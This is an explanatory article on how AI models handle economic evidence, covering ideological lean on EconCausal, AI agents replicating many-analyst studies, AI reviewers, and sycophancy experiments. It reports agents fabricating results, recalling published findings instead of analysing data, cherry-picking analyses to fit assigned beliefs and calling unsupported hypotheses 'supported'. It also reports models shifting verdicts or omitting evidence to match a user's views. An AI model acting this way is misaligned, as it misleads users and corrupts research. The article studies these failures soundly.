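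The models are more accurate than this, so a fairer comparison is with someone who knows some answers and guesses the rest in the same proportions. In the table, each guesser knows enough answers to match the models' overall accuracy. The comparison assumes that the guesser always picks one of the two sides, whereas the models sometimes chose another answer.

| | Right when intervention side was right | Right when market side was right | Gap (points) |
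|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models | 72.5% | 64.1% | 8.5 |
| Guesser who knows 36% of answers | 73.1% | 63.3% | 9.9 |
| Open models | 66.1% | 51.9% | 14.2 |
| Guesser who knows 18% of answers | 65.5% | 52.8% | 12.7 |

The base rate could therefore explain the entire gap in closed models and most of it in open ones. Lee and colleagues note that models' predictions track the base rate closely. When models chose one of the two sides, they chose intervention 59.5% of the time, less than 2 points above the share of published findings on that side.

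The difficulty-matched check can't exclude this explanation. Matching equalises the number of findings on each side, but someone who guesses intervention 57.7% of the time will still have the same accuracy gap.

A second measure in the paper is more informative. It counts the errors that favour each side and divides the difference by the total number of errors:

Error lean = 100 × (errors towards intervention − errors towards markets) ÷ all errors

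The guesser wrongly chooses intervention on 57.7% of the 371 market findings and wrongly chooses markets on 42.3% of the 507 intervention findings. Each comes to 214 errors, so the guesser's error lean is zero on the full set. A positive score therefore means that a model chose intervention more often than the base rate would explain.

Closed models scored +2.3 on average and open models +7.3, where a positive score means more errors towards intervention than towards markets. In 878 answers, that is about 6 extra errors towards intervention for a typical closed model and about 26 for a typical open model. Five models erred more often towards markets, including Claude Opus 4.6 (−10.2) and Gemini 3 Flash (−7.3). With around 270 errors per model, chance alone could produce a score of roughly 12 in either direction, so these individual results may mean little. Chance is a less likely explanation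 for Qwen3 8B's score of +16.9.

Even a clear lean needn't be ideological. If a guesser knew only that most findings favoured intervention, they would score highest by choosing intervention every time, and all their errors would then favour intervention. Most findings may favour it because interventions worked more often than their critics expected, because economists chose to study the ones most likely to work, or because journals preferred papers that reported success. A model trained on the literature would learn the same pattern in each case.

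There is some evidence that post-training adds to the lean. When the researchers compared two Qwen3 models before and after instruction training, the error lean rose from −2.0 to +9.6 in one and from +1.9 to +16.9 in the other, while overall accuracy improved. Both models come from the same company, so the result may not hold for other developers' training.

The accuracy gap is also no reason for a user to be more suspicious of a verdict on the intervention side. If each of a typical closed model's errors fell on one side or the other, about 73% of its intervention verdicts would match the published finding, compared with 63% of its market verdicts. The market verdicts are less reliable on this benchmark because fewer of the findings support that side, and whether they are also less reliable about the world depends on how fairly the journals represent it.

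### Leaning in values

Models can also favour one side when they recommend policies. *Left Leaning Models* (Chupilkin, 2025) studied this with a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a choice at once to measure how much each one matters. GPT-4o mini played a minister or central bank governor deciding on a fiscal stimulus, an interest-rate change, a trade deal, a tax reform or a regulatory reform. Each proposal came with a higher or lower forecast for each of seven outcomes, giving 128 combinations per policy and 640 in total. The model rated each combination 100 times, from 0 (definitely reject) to 100 (definitely adopt).

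| Outcome | Higher version compared with lower | Effect on rating |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | higher rate, or about 5% | −15.9 |
| Environmental harm | emissions and pollution rise, or fall | −14.5 |
| Income inequality | Gini coefficient up 2 points, or down 2 | −14.3 |
| Financial instability | bank stress more likely, or system stable | −12.7 |
| Public debt | 90% of GDP, or below 60% | −9.0 |
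| Inflation | 5%, or about 2% | −7.1 |
| Economic growth | up 2 points, or up 0.5 | +2.9 |

The Gini coefficient measures how unequally income is distributed. Chupilkin also gave the fiscal stimulus scenario to GPT-4o, two Claude models and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Unemployment had the largest effect in every model, ranging from 12 to 42 points, while growth never moved the rating by more than about 6 points. He concludes that models lean left on economic policy.

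The ranking depends heavily on the versions he chose. Both versions of growth are good news and differ by only 1.5 percentage points, while the two versions of inequality move in opposite directions. Growth might well have mattered far more if the lower version had been a recession. The phrase "cares more about inequality than growth" also has no clear meaning, because there is no rate for converting a point of growth into points on the Gini scale.

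The label "left" is also questionable. People across the political spectrum commonly dislike unemployment and bank failures, and dislike of public debt is usually associated with the right. Public debt affected the ratings three times as much as growth did. Chupilkin didn't give the same proposals to economists or voters, so the experiment can't show whether the models differ from either group. Gürdal and Torul compared models with individual economists, but their two measures of political lean gave opposite results.

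The experiment is more useful for separating preferences from errors. Chupilkin supplied the forecasts, so the model only had to weigh each policy's outcomes, not predict them, and no study could show that a rating of 60 should have been 70. EconCausal instead tests whether a model can tell what a study found, which doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

A model's preference may not lead to the recommendation one would expect. The CBO expected a $15 federal minimum wage to cost jobs but reduce poverty, so a model that put heavy weight on unemployment might oppose the increase, while one that put more weight on poverty might support it. A third model might wrongly predict that the increase would cost no jobs, which is a different kind of mistake. Users can deal with the first two models by asking for the estimates and deciding for themselves how to weigh the outcomes. That won't help with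 the third, because its estimate of job losses would be wrong.

A model's values may influence its beliefs about facts, as people's values sometimes do. GPT-4o mini is one of two models in both Chupilkin's experiment and the ideology test. It was 17.2 points more accurate when the intervention side was right, one of the largest gaps among the 20 models. But its error lean was only +6.3, which is within the range of chance, so its strong dislike of unemployment and inequality has not been linked to its mistakes about what studies found.

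## What happens when a model analyses the data itself?

A model that predicts what studies found inherits any flaws in those studies. An AI agent, which is a model that can write code, run it and respond to the results, can instead analyse the data itself. An agent could estimate the effect of California's $20 minimum wage by downloading employment records and choosing states to compare with California. It would face the same choices that have led Clemens and Dube to different answers.

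### Why competent teams reach different answers

In a many-analysts study, independent teams answer one question from the same data. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes one in which 29 teams examined whether football referees gave more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. In another, 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

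Teams can disagree like this without anyone making a mistake. In the immigration study, a team could measure immigration by how many foreign-born people live in a country or by how many arrive, and use any of six survey questions about social policy. If there were also five reasonable sets of other factors to adjust for, that would already make 2 × 6 × 5 = 60 possible analyses. Researchers call such choices "forks", and a published paper usually shows only a few of the possible analyses.

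Some of the most important analytical choices come before the statistics. In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (Huntington-Klein, Portner and McCarthy, 2025), 146 teams did the same task three times under tightening rules. When the rules prescribed a research design, the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the estimates) rose slightly, to 4.0 percentage points, which Huntington-Klein and colleagues attribute largely to teams not fully following the design. When the teams also received pre-cleaned data, the range fell to 2.4 points. Readers seldom see the decisions about which people to include, but these evidently caused a good deal of the disagreement. Some disagreement remained even with identical data and a shared design.

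The largest of these studies in finance had 164 teams test six hypotheses on 720 million trades in European stock index futures. Its organisers, Albert Menkveld and colleagues, called the spread between teams' results a "nonstandard error", by analogy with the standard error, which measures chance variation. The study took about 27 person-years of work, according to *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026). Such studies are rare because they take so much work, but AI agents can do them with little human labour.

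### Agents given the same tasks

Serafin Grundl had three AI agent systems repeat the 146-team study's task of estimating how eligibility for DACA affected full-time employment. DACA is a US programme that lets some immigrants who arrived as children stay and work. The agents and the human economists got similar median estimates, but the human estimates had wider tails, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists*. The agents' estimates still varied a lot. RM Compare's *When AI Beats Economists* (2026) reports that repeated runs of the same model sometimes gave effects of opposite sign, so a single run can't show whether a second would contradict it.

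The finance task produced a clearer difference between agents and people. In *AI "Errors"*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) gave GPT-5.2 the same instructions as the 164 teams. The data were confidential, so the model received only a description of them and wrote code that the researchers ran on their own computers. Gao and Xiao put the number of runs at 158. The model's estimates generally varied less than the human ones, and on the hypotheses that required more choices, they were also systematically higher or lower.

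Huang and colleagues traced the shift mainly to how GPT-5.2 measured change over time. The model usually fitted a straight line through the values, while many human teams averaged the relative change from one period to the next. These methods can give very different results. If a measure goes from 1 to 2 and back to 1, the relative changes are +100% and −50%, which average +25%, but a straight line fitted through the three values is flat. Some human teams also removed outliers or excluded the opening and closing periods of trading, which the model rarely did.

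The shift remained when the researchers compared GPT-5.2 with only the best-rated human work. They call these departures "AI errors" but take no position on which side is right, and they note that some human choices are debatable. In the example above, the straight line gives the more sensible answer.

Gao and Xiao ran 150 agents using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on six similar hypotheses about a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. The interquartile range of the estimated trends was narrowest for one measure of trading costs, at 0.43% a year, and widest for trading volume, at 10.69% a year. Whether agents counted dollars or shares explained 95% of the variance in the volume estimates. Among agents that made the same choice, the range was at most 0.25%. The fund's price rose over the period, so dollar volume grew faster than share volume, and both answers were correct for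 what they measured.

The agents' choices also depended on which model they ran on. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each tended to choose particular measures, and much of the spread came from differences between the two. An agent's answer to a loosely worded question may therefore depend partly on which model the product uses.

Bertran and colleagues specified in advance what the agents should measure, to rule out disagreements about it. They ran agents 4,946 times, using four models and three data sets: the football data, an experiment on AI-assisted programming, and surveys on television news and political views. An AI auditor rejected a third of the runs. In pilot runs, some agents had invented their results, and others had recalled the published football findings instead of analysing the data. Even among the runs that passed, estimates of the effect of television news ranged from negative to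 positive.

AI agents sometimes try more analyses than people do. In *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each on the immigration data and compared them with 20 of the 73 human teams. The human teams fitted 342 statistical models, Codex 359 and Claude Code 1,058. Claude Code's additional models did not produce a wider range of answers. With each run or team weighted equally, 3.8% of its estimates were significantly positive, compared with 19.4% of the human teams' estimates. In all three groups, most estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

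### Why a narrow spread is not accuracy

It is tempting to trust whichever group agrees more closely. But estimates can be close together because everyone made the same bad choice. The mean squared error, a standard measure of inaccuracy, separates the two things:

Mean squared error = (average estimate − true effect)² + variance of the estimates

Suppose a wage rise lowered fast-food employment in California by 2%. Five human teams each choose different comparison states, while five AI agents all choose the same ones. Employment in the agents' states fell by 3% for unrelated reasons, but California's would have stayed flat without the wage rise. Subtracting that fall adds 3 points to every agent's estimate, which turns a 2% loss into a gain of about 1%.

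| | Estimates (%) | Average | Variance | Squared error of the average | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human teams | −6, −3, −2, −1, +1 | −2.2 | 5.36 | 0.04 | 5.40 |
| Agents | +0.8, +0.9, +1.0, +1.1, +1.2 | +1.0 | 0.02 | 9.00 | 9.02 |

The agents' estimates lie within 0.4 points of each other and the human teams' within 7, but four of the five teams got the sign right and no agent did. Running a thousand more agents would only give a more precise estimate of the same wrong answer. If the comparison the agents shared had been a good one, they would have done better than almost every human team. Someone who doesn't know the true effect can calculate the variance of the estimates but not the squared error of their average, so they can't tell from the spread alone whether the shared comparison was good.

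A milder version of this may have occurred in the immigration study. Both Claude Code and Codex differed from the human teams on a scale that combined several survey questions. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), a later version of the paper, suggests that both agents tended to build the scale from a more uniform set of questions, while the human teams chose different combinations based on their theories. Sociologists are the ones to judge whether the agents' scale is better, and the agreement between the two agents doesn't settle it.

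Closer agreement can also come from copying. Gao and Xiao had agents revise their work after written reviews by other agents, and the spread barely changed. When they then showed the agents the five top-rated reports, the spread collapsed, largely because the agents imitated them. A user who saw only the final round would think the agents had independently confirmed one another.

### Giving an agent a belief, or a goal

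Human researchers' opinions may influence their analytical choices. Bertran and colleagues note that the original football and immigration studies found only weak links between analysts' prior beliefs and their results, but a later reanalysis of the immigration study found that researchers' views predicted their methods and conclusions. Experimenters can randomly assign opinions to AI agents, which they can't do with economists.

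Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, had Claude Code agents analyse data on four disputed questions, about immigration, coffee, social media and gut bacteria. They gave each agent a persona, a short paragraph stating one of two opposing beliefs, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the hundred to report. Twenty agents per persona produced 160 reports in total.

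Agents with the pro-immigration persona tended to report that immigration raised support for the welfare state, and those with the anti-immigration persona that it lowered support. The average gap between their estimates was 0.020, or 2 percentage points of support for each one-point rise in the immigrant share. Among 42 human teams with a stated view, the gap was 0.028. The researchers then shuffled the data so that immigration had no real connection with attitudes. The two personas' estimates still differed by 0.008, which is 40% of the original gap and can't have come from a real effect of immigration.

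After the first round, the two personas had almost identical results. The gap grew as the agents decided what to try next. One anti-immigration agent treated a small negative estimate as evidence of harm. A pro-immigration agent with nearly the same estimate attributed it to differences between countries and adjusted for them. That adjustment is defensible, and many economists would make it. The bias came from questioning only the estimates that went against the persona's view, then reporting one that supported it from the hundred available. A reader of the final report would see only the last analysis, which would look respectable.

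Bertran and colleagues found that telling an agent a hypothesis was plausible or implausible changed its conclusions only modestly, while telling it to look for supporting analyses changed them a great deal. The share of runs that endorsed the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the data set, between the most sceptical prompt and the one that most strongly encouraged a search for support. The auditor caught many of the worst cases but did not remove the effect.

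In the study by Alizadeh and colleagues, stated beliefs did not meaningfully change estimates or verdicts either. Miao and colleagues may have found a larger effect because their agents had to search through a hundred analyses and report just one, which gives a belief many chances to affect the result. The studies also used different models, so this is only a guess.

In the immigration study, an explicit request to confirm the hypothesis did change Claude Code's conclusions substantially, without a comparable change in its estimates. The request mainly affected how it interpreted its results, and it barely affected Codex. For example, an agent might adopt the rule that the hypothesis is supported if at least four of six estimates are negative and significant, find that only two are, and still write "supported". Every number in its report may be correct, but a careful reader can catch the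 mismatch by comparing the conclusion with the results. The selective searching that Miao and colleagues found is harder to detect, because the final report may contain no inconsistency.

As a remedy, Miao and colleagues propose having agents run many plausible analyses, each of which costs about $1.68. The "m-value" is the probability that one picked at random would give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. By this measure, 13.5% of the human immigration analyses fell in the most extreme 5%, nearly three times the share expected if teams had picked analyses at random from the same range. But an ordinary human analysis will look extreme if agents explore a narrower range than people do, as GPT-5.2 did in the finance task. The m-value is therefore most useful when the agents cover the choices that human experts consider reasonable.

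Gao and Xiao instead have one agent list the points in a published study where the analysis could have been done differently, and another decide which options are valid before anyone sees the results. They tried this on ten studies from a management journal, for tens of dollars each. The direction of the published effect mostly held across the valid analyses, but its statistical significance often didn't. For a disputed policy, a list of the choices that change the answer seems much more useful than one agent's verdict.

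### AI reviewers that prefer AI work

Someone who can't check an agent's analysis might ask another model to review it. Grundl did this with 300 comparison groups. In each, a reviewer model ranked one human submission against three from AI agents, looking at both code and write-up. The reviewers were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. On average, all three ranked Codex with GPT-5.4 first, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex second, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 third and the human researchers last.

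Models favouring their own work can't explain this order, because Opus 4.6 ranked its own submissions third and Gemini had none in the contest. The reviewers may have been right: the wider tails in the human estimates could reflect real mistakes, which a model that reads code carefully might find. But all three reviewers could also favour the way AI agents document their work, and Grundl did not have human experts rank the same submissions. Nobody knows the true effect of DACA eligibility, so the ranking can't show that the preferred analyses were closer to it. The similar medians suggest that a typical AI answer was not very different from a typical human one.

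Miao and colleagues compared an AI reviewer with human reviewers. The AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 agent reports. Three people with doctoral-level statistical training then judged 40 of the reports without knowing that AI had produced them, and a majority of the three passed 31. The AI reviewer agreed with the majority on 28 of the 40 (70%), which the researchers describe as moderate agreement. But if it also passed 86% of these 40, it would agree with the majority about 70% of the time even if it chose which reports to fail at random (0.86 × 0.775 + 0.14 × 0.225 = 0.70). The human reviewers did not agree closely with each other, so part of the difficulty lies in the task. Even so, the 70% agreement is little evidence that the AI reviewer could identify the analyses that experts would reject.

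Bertran and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor, and it was also one of the four models audited. It rejected 18% of its own runs and between 26% and 48% of the other models' runs. Sonnet may have been the best analyst of the four, but a different auditor would have made the comparison more convincing. Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026) use a better design in *Just Ask the Model*, comparing GPT-5 Pro's ratings of research papers with those of paid experts. They say there is little field evidence on how reliably models evaluate research.

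Work that ranks first can still contain serious mistakes. An AI verifier checked 1,000 papers by an AI system that evaluates policies and found at least one severe error in 842, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is swallowing maths. Is economics next?*. A separate check of 100 papers accepted by leading economics journals found a grave error in about one in ten. The checks used different methods, and journals had already rejected many weaker papers, so the figures don't fairly compare AI with economists. They do suggest that AI reviewers can be harsh about AI work when asked to find errors rather than rank submissions.

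Galiani, López and Sosa (2026), in *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, found that agents avoid almost all the failures in which a program crashes or returns incomplete results, but only about half of those in which it runs and returns a wrong number. Most of the remaining failures are therefore hard for anyone to notice, because the program appears to have worked.

### A sample that people have checked

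Economists also use models to label thousands of documents for statistical analysis. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, argue that researchers cannot trust estimates based on these labels without a validation sample, a set of documents that people have labelled too. In their applications to finance and political economy, switching the model or rewording the prompt changed the size, sign and significance of the estimates, and without human labels a researcher cannot tell which estimates to believe.

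A model with high average accuracy can still produce a false finding if its errors are more common on one side of a comparison. Suppose a researcher uses a model to identify reports of job losses in 5,000 newspaper articles from states that raised their minimum wage and 5,000 from states that did not. In both groups, 30% of the articles report job losses. The model makes no errors in the second group, but in the first it wrongly labels another 10% of the articles as reporting job losses, perhaps because they quote someone's warning. It is right about 95% of all the articles, but its labels create a false difference between the groups, with job losses reported in 40% of articles from states that raised their minimum wage and 30% from the others.

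The researcher can correct this by reading a random sample of articles from each group:

Corrected share = model's share in all articles + average of (human label − model label) in the sample

In a sample of 200 from the first group, the average difference would be about −10 percentage points, which brings the share back to 30%. The corrected share has a standard error of about 2.2 points, compared with about 3.2 points if the researcher used only the 200 human labels. This is what Ludwig and colleagues mean when they describe model outputs as amplifying a validation sample, not substituting for it.

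Their method requires a measurement that the researcher would accept as correct if people had time to make it for every document. Careful reading can establish whether an article reports job losses, but not whether the law caused them. A validation sample can therefore make the inputs to an agent's analysis more trustworthy without showing that its estimate of the $20 wage's effect is correct. Researchers could test whether an agent recovers a known effect planted in artificial data, but economists would still have to decide whether conditions in California resemble those built into the data.

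## Does the verdict change with the person who asks?

Most of the tests described so far asked models neutral questions. Real users often mention that they own a restaurant, vote Republican or already think the $20 wage reduced employment. These details shouldn't change a model's verdict, because they have no bearing on what happened to employment in California, but experiments suggest that they often do.

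### How ratings reward agreement

In post-training, developers often use raters' choices to train a reward model, a second system that predicts which of two answers raters will prefer. They then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, so any preference raters have for agreement carries over to the language model.

This can happen even if raters also value accuracy. Suppose, as an invented example, that raters prefer a right answer to a wrong one only 55% of the time, and prefer an answer they agree with 60% of the time. A common type of reward model converts each preference into the logarithm of its odds:

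Bonus for being right = ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45) = 0.20

Bonus for agreeing = ln(0.60 ÷ 0.40) = 0.41

A wrong answer that agrees with the user then outscores a right one that doesn't. If raters could identify the right answer 70% of the time, its bonus would be 0.85 and it would outscore the wrong one. The problem should therefore be worst on contested claims, which raters are least able to check.

*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) cites Ethan Perez and colleagues (2022) and Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023) as establishing that models trained to follow instructions tend to match users' beliefs at the expense of the truth. Sharma's team found that models often abandoned correct answers to factual questions when the user replied with a challenge such as "Are you sure?", according to *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy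 in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026). In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was sycophantic. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 models, cites documentation of that withdrawal and of a post-training reward meant to counter sycophancy. Post-training can therefore work against sycophancy as well as produce it.

### When a model should change its answer

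A model that changes its answer isn't necessarily sycophantic, because the user may have supplied a good reason. The likelihood ratio that Goldman applies to experts' agreement also determines how far a piece of information should change a verdict:

New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a model gives a 70% probability to the claim that the $20 wage reduced employment, which is odds of 7 to 3. The user then pastes in a new study whose result is half as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds become 3.5 to 3, so the probability should fall to 54%. If the user instead writes only "Are you sure?", and would be equally likely to write it whether the claim was true or false, the probability should stay at 70%. A labour economist might ask more often after a mistake, which would make the question weak evidence of an error, but most people who need a model's verdict can't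 spot its mistakes.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) applies a similar idea to other people's opinions. Its prompts attribute an answer to the user, a neutral third party, an expert or an authority, and some state that a source is right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. For a yes-or-no claim that starts at 70%, the right response depends heavily on that figure:

| What the user adds | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
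|---|---|---|
| A study with a result half as likely if the claim is true | 0.5 | 54% |
| "Are you sure?" | 1 | 70% |
| A source that is right 90% of the time says the claim is false | 0.11 | 21% |
| A source that is right 50% of the time says it is false | 1 | 70% |
| A source that is right 20% of the time says it is false | 4 | 90% |

In the last row, the source is wrong so often that its denial supports the claim.

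By the same reasoning, a user's opinion should count the same as that of an equally well-informed third party. *BASIL* (2025) compared the effects of attributing a belief to each. On its index of belief change, models moved by 0.48 in one set of results and 1.11 in another when the belief was the user's, and by −0.11 and 0.25 when it was a third party's. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) tested models on questions with known answers after the user had stated a wrong one. Models agreed with the wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average, and between 46.6% and 95.1% depending on the model. Describing the user as a beginner, an intermediate or an advanced student of the subject changed a model's rate by no more than 4.4 percentage points. If the models had been treating the opinion as evidence, they should have agreed noticeably more often with advanced users.

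### Saying who you are and saying what you think

A user's identity can suggest an opinion the user hasn't stated. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested identity and stated opinion separately, using 450 policy dilemmas, 90 of them about the economy, including the minimum wage, tax and trade. Each dilemma came with an invented news item that gave evidence for both sides. In one, a city raises its minimum wage, low-wage workers' hourly earnings rise by 20%, and 12% of small businesses report moving to neighbouring areas.

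Thirteen models commented on each item by itself, then with a description of the user's political group, a first-person opinion, or both. Three models, two of which were also among the thirteen, scored the comments from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

Every model moved towards the position typical of the user's group, although the user had expressed no view. The gap between responses to right-leaning and left-leaning groups was 15.8 points for Kimi K2.5 but only 4.6 for Llama 3.3 70B. When users stated an opinion, Llama had the larger gap, at 10.3 points, while Kimi's was −5.2, meaning that it moved away from the stated opinion. Across all 13 models, the rankings on these two measures had a correlation of −0.76. Testing only stated opinions would therefore miss how strongly Kimi responds to the user's group.

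Two signals together shifted the verdict about as much as the stronger one did alone. When the signals conflicted, the models sometimes moved in the direction of the label. For example, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B both moved about 7 points to the right when a user from the "Committed Conservatives" group argued for a left-leaning position.

The prompt may have encouraged this. It included a request for an opinion and a statement that the model was "providing an analysis for a user whose background is provided below", which a model could reasonably take as a request to tailor the answer. The scores are also approximate, since the judges' average scores correlated at 0.63 with people's ratings on a sample of 100 responses. The finding that all 13 models moved in the expected direction is more reliable than the size of any one model's shift.

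### Asking for an opinion and arguing for one

Nogueira and colleagues compared two versions of a conversation, with Claude Opus 4.6 playing the user for five turns. In the direct version, the user kept asking for the model's opinion with growing insistence. In the debate version, the user never asked for it but argued one side with facts, data and examples. The conversations covered 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese, 11 of them on Brazil's economy, such as a wealth tax, free trade and whether a cash transfer programme works.

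The researchers tested each topic with a user who supported the claim, one who opposed it and one who was undecided. They called a model sycophantic on a topic if its last answers agreed with both the supporter and the opponent.

| Model | Sycophantic when asked directly | Sycophantic in debate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34.2% | 94.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.1% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 76.3% |
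| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.7% | 36.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 31.6% | 23.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.3% | 7.9% |
| Median of 13 models | 50.0% | 78.9% |

Nogueira and colleagues describe debate as raising sycophancy two to three times, but the median rose by a factor of about 1.6. Llama's sycophancy also jumped partly because it refused less often. It refused to take a side in 29.8% of the direct conversations, which kept it from agreeing with both sides, but in almost none of the debates.

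The evidence that users supplied in debates probably justifies at most a small part of the models' agreement with them. The usual arguments about wealth taxes appear many times in training data, and an argument that has already affected a model's verdict shouldn't affect it again. Some models also gave way to users who argued against vaccines, human-caused climate change or evolution, where the evidence models already have is overwhelming.

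A further experiment varied the skill of the arguer. The researchers took 200 cases in which a model had favoured one side with an undecided user, then had another model argue for the other side. Claude Opus 4.6 changed the verdict in 71.0% of cases, and the much weaker Sabiazinho-4 did so in 58.6%. When the model had started neutral, they succeeded in 83.6% and 77.3% of conversations respectively. Better arguing helped, especially against an existing position, but the weaker model still succeeded in most cases.

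Kaur (2025), in *Echoes of Agreement*, found similar shifts in four older models after adding a single argument to political propositions. The models were "fickle" about whether charity is better than social security, but rigid about whether governments should penalise businesses that mislead the public. The strength of the argument affected how often models moved in its direction, as it also would if they were updating properly. In one exception, Llama 3.2's average rating moved towards agreement even when the prompt contained an argument against the proposition.

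The results for particular topics are noisy. When Nogueira and colleagues repeated 148 conversations with identical settings, the verdict was the same 79% of the time. A single debate about free trade therefore doesn't show how a model will respond to the next user who raises the subject, though the overall rates are more dependable.

### What a long history adds

Chatbots increasingly store information about their users, so someone's views may affect an answer weeks after they mentioned them. Jain and colleagues studied this with 38 American students who used a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers gave several models either a student's full conversation history or a short memory profile extracted from it, and asked for advice on ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. An answer counted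 as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

Memory profiles raised the rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. Full histories raised it by only 12, 2 and 4 points for the same models. Neither changed the rate significantly for GPT-5.1. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may explain much of their larger effect. Conversations that contained nothing about the student also raised the rate, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini, so some of the effect of a long history is unrelated to the user.

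In the second task, which is closer to economics, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each suggested one government policy on topics including inflation, trade and taxes, with and without access to the student's history. Students rated how closely each suggestion reflected their politics on a four-point scale. Access to the history alone made no significant difference. But when a model could describe a student's politics very accurately, students rated its suggestions about a quarter to half a point closer to their views than when it could infer nothing.

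Sycophancy about personal conflicts may not predict sycophancy about evidence. Telling a student they were right to skip a party spares their feelings, whereas a claim about employment usually has little to do with the user's self-image. The policy task is more relevant, but there are many reasonable policies on inflation, and a model can choose one that suits the user without saying anything false.

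### Verdict, evidence and tone

Sycophancy can change a model's verdict, the evidence it presents or only its tone. Suppose two people ask about the $20 wage, and one of them thinks it reduced employment. If the model tells that person employment fell and tells the other it didn't, the verdict has changed. If it calls the evidence mixed in both answers but describes Clemens's estimates to one person and Reich's to the other, the evidence has changed. If both people get the same findings but one answer opens with "You're right to be worried", only the tone has changed.

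Users can detect a changed verdict by asking again in a new conversation and taking the other side. They can usually recognize flattery, and it does little harm if the evidence is the same. A changed selection of evidence is the hardest to notice, because every sentence in the answer may be true. In an example from Fu and colleagues, a news item about stricter air quality rules reported a 22% rise in renewable energy investment and a 12% rise in manufacturers' compliance costs. When a conservative user complained about the rules, Llama 3.3 expressed concern for local businesses and families, suggested "a more balanced approach", and never mentioned the investment. Anyone who had read the item could spot that omission, but users couldn't notice that an answer left out Reich's study if they had never heard of it.

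The judges in that experiment flagged responses that omitted one side's facts or arguments. On economic topics, the published rates averaged about 5% across the 13 models when the model knew nothing about the user, about 20% when it had a description of the user's group, 25% when it had the user's stated opinion and 37% when it had both. The judges flagged loaded or uneven wording in about 80% of responses whether or not the user had stated an opinion. By this measure, the models' choice of evidence changed far more than their tone.

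Fu and colleagues argue that users are less likely to detect bias caused by an identity label, since the responses look more balanced. On economic topics, however, a label led to nearly as many omissions as an opinion did. Users may still be less suspicious there, because they never told the model what they wanted to hear. Agreement also makes users less suspicious. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews research in which participants rated sycophantic models as less biased.

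### From values to findings

Few tests of sycophancy seem to use economic claims with known published findings. The experiments above mostly cover political positions, personal advice or questions with undisputed answers, so any conclusion about sycophancy on a claim such as "the $20 wage reduced employment" is an inference.

Results on value questions may overstate the problem. If a user says that reducing poverty matters more to them than preserving jobs, a model can properly change its answer to "Should the minimum wage rise?" but not its estimate of the jobs lost. Many of the topics in Fu's and Nogueira's studies mix value questions with empirical ones, so some of the shifts they recorded may be reasonable adjustments to what the user cares about.

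Results on settled facts may understate sycophancy about contested findings. When users asked directly, nearly all the large models in Nogueira's study held to the scientific consensus, presumably because their training text supports it so heavily. Models know much less about disputed economic findings, as their poor results on insignificant effects in EconCausal suggest. Models that started neutral were also easier to persuade than those that already favoured a side. Sycophancy about contested findings therefore seems likely to be closer to the levels found for values than to those found for settled science, although this is an inference, not a measurement.

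A simple, direct test would be to ask a model each EconCausal question three times: once neutrally, once as a user who expects a positive effect, and once as a user who expects a negative one. The published finding would be the same each time, so any difference in the model's accuracy would be due to what the user said.

### Reducing sycophancy without making models stubborn

Instructions alone may not help much. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) tried eight system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), including one that explicitly warned against sycophancy. Even with the best prompt, GPT-4o mini gave the sycophantic answer 89.0% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 77.2%. Fu and colleagues gave models a political persona of their own, which changed a model's starting position but hardly affected how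 far a user could move it.

Extra training has had mixed results. When Shi and colleagues trained Llama on examples that included firm replies to sycophantic prompts, its share of non-sycophantic answers rose from 3.7% to 9.6%, a large relative gain but still a very poor score. They also dispute Ibrahim and colleagues' claim that training models to be warm makes them more sycophantic. In Qwen3 8B, training on ordinary conversations lowered the non-sycophantic share from 6.4% to 4.1%, and training on warm rewrites of the same conversations lowered it to 4.4%, so warmth did no additional damage in that model. These are small or older models, and the low rates of sycophancy for Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2 in debates suggest that some developers' training works much better.

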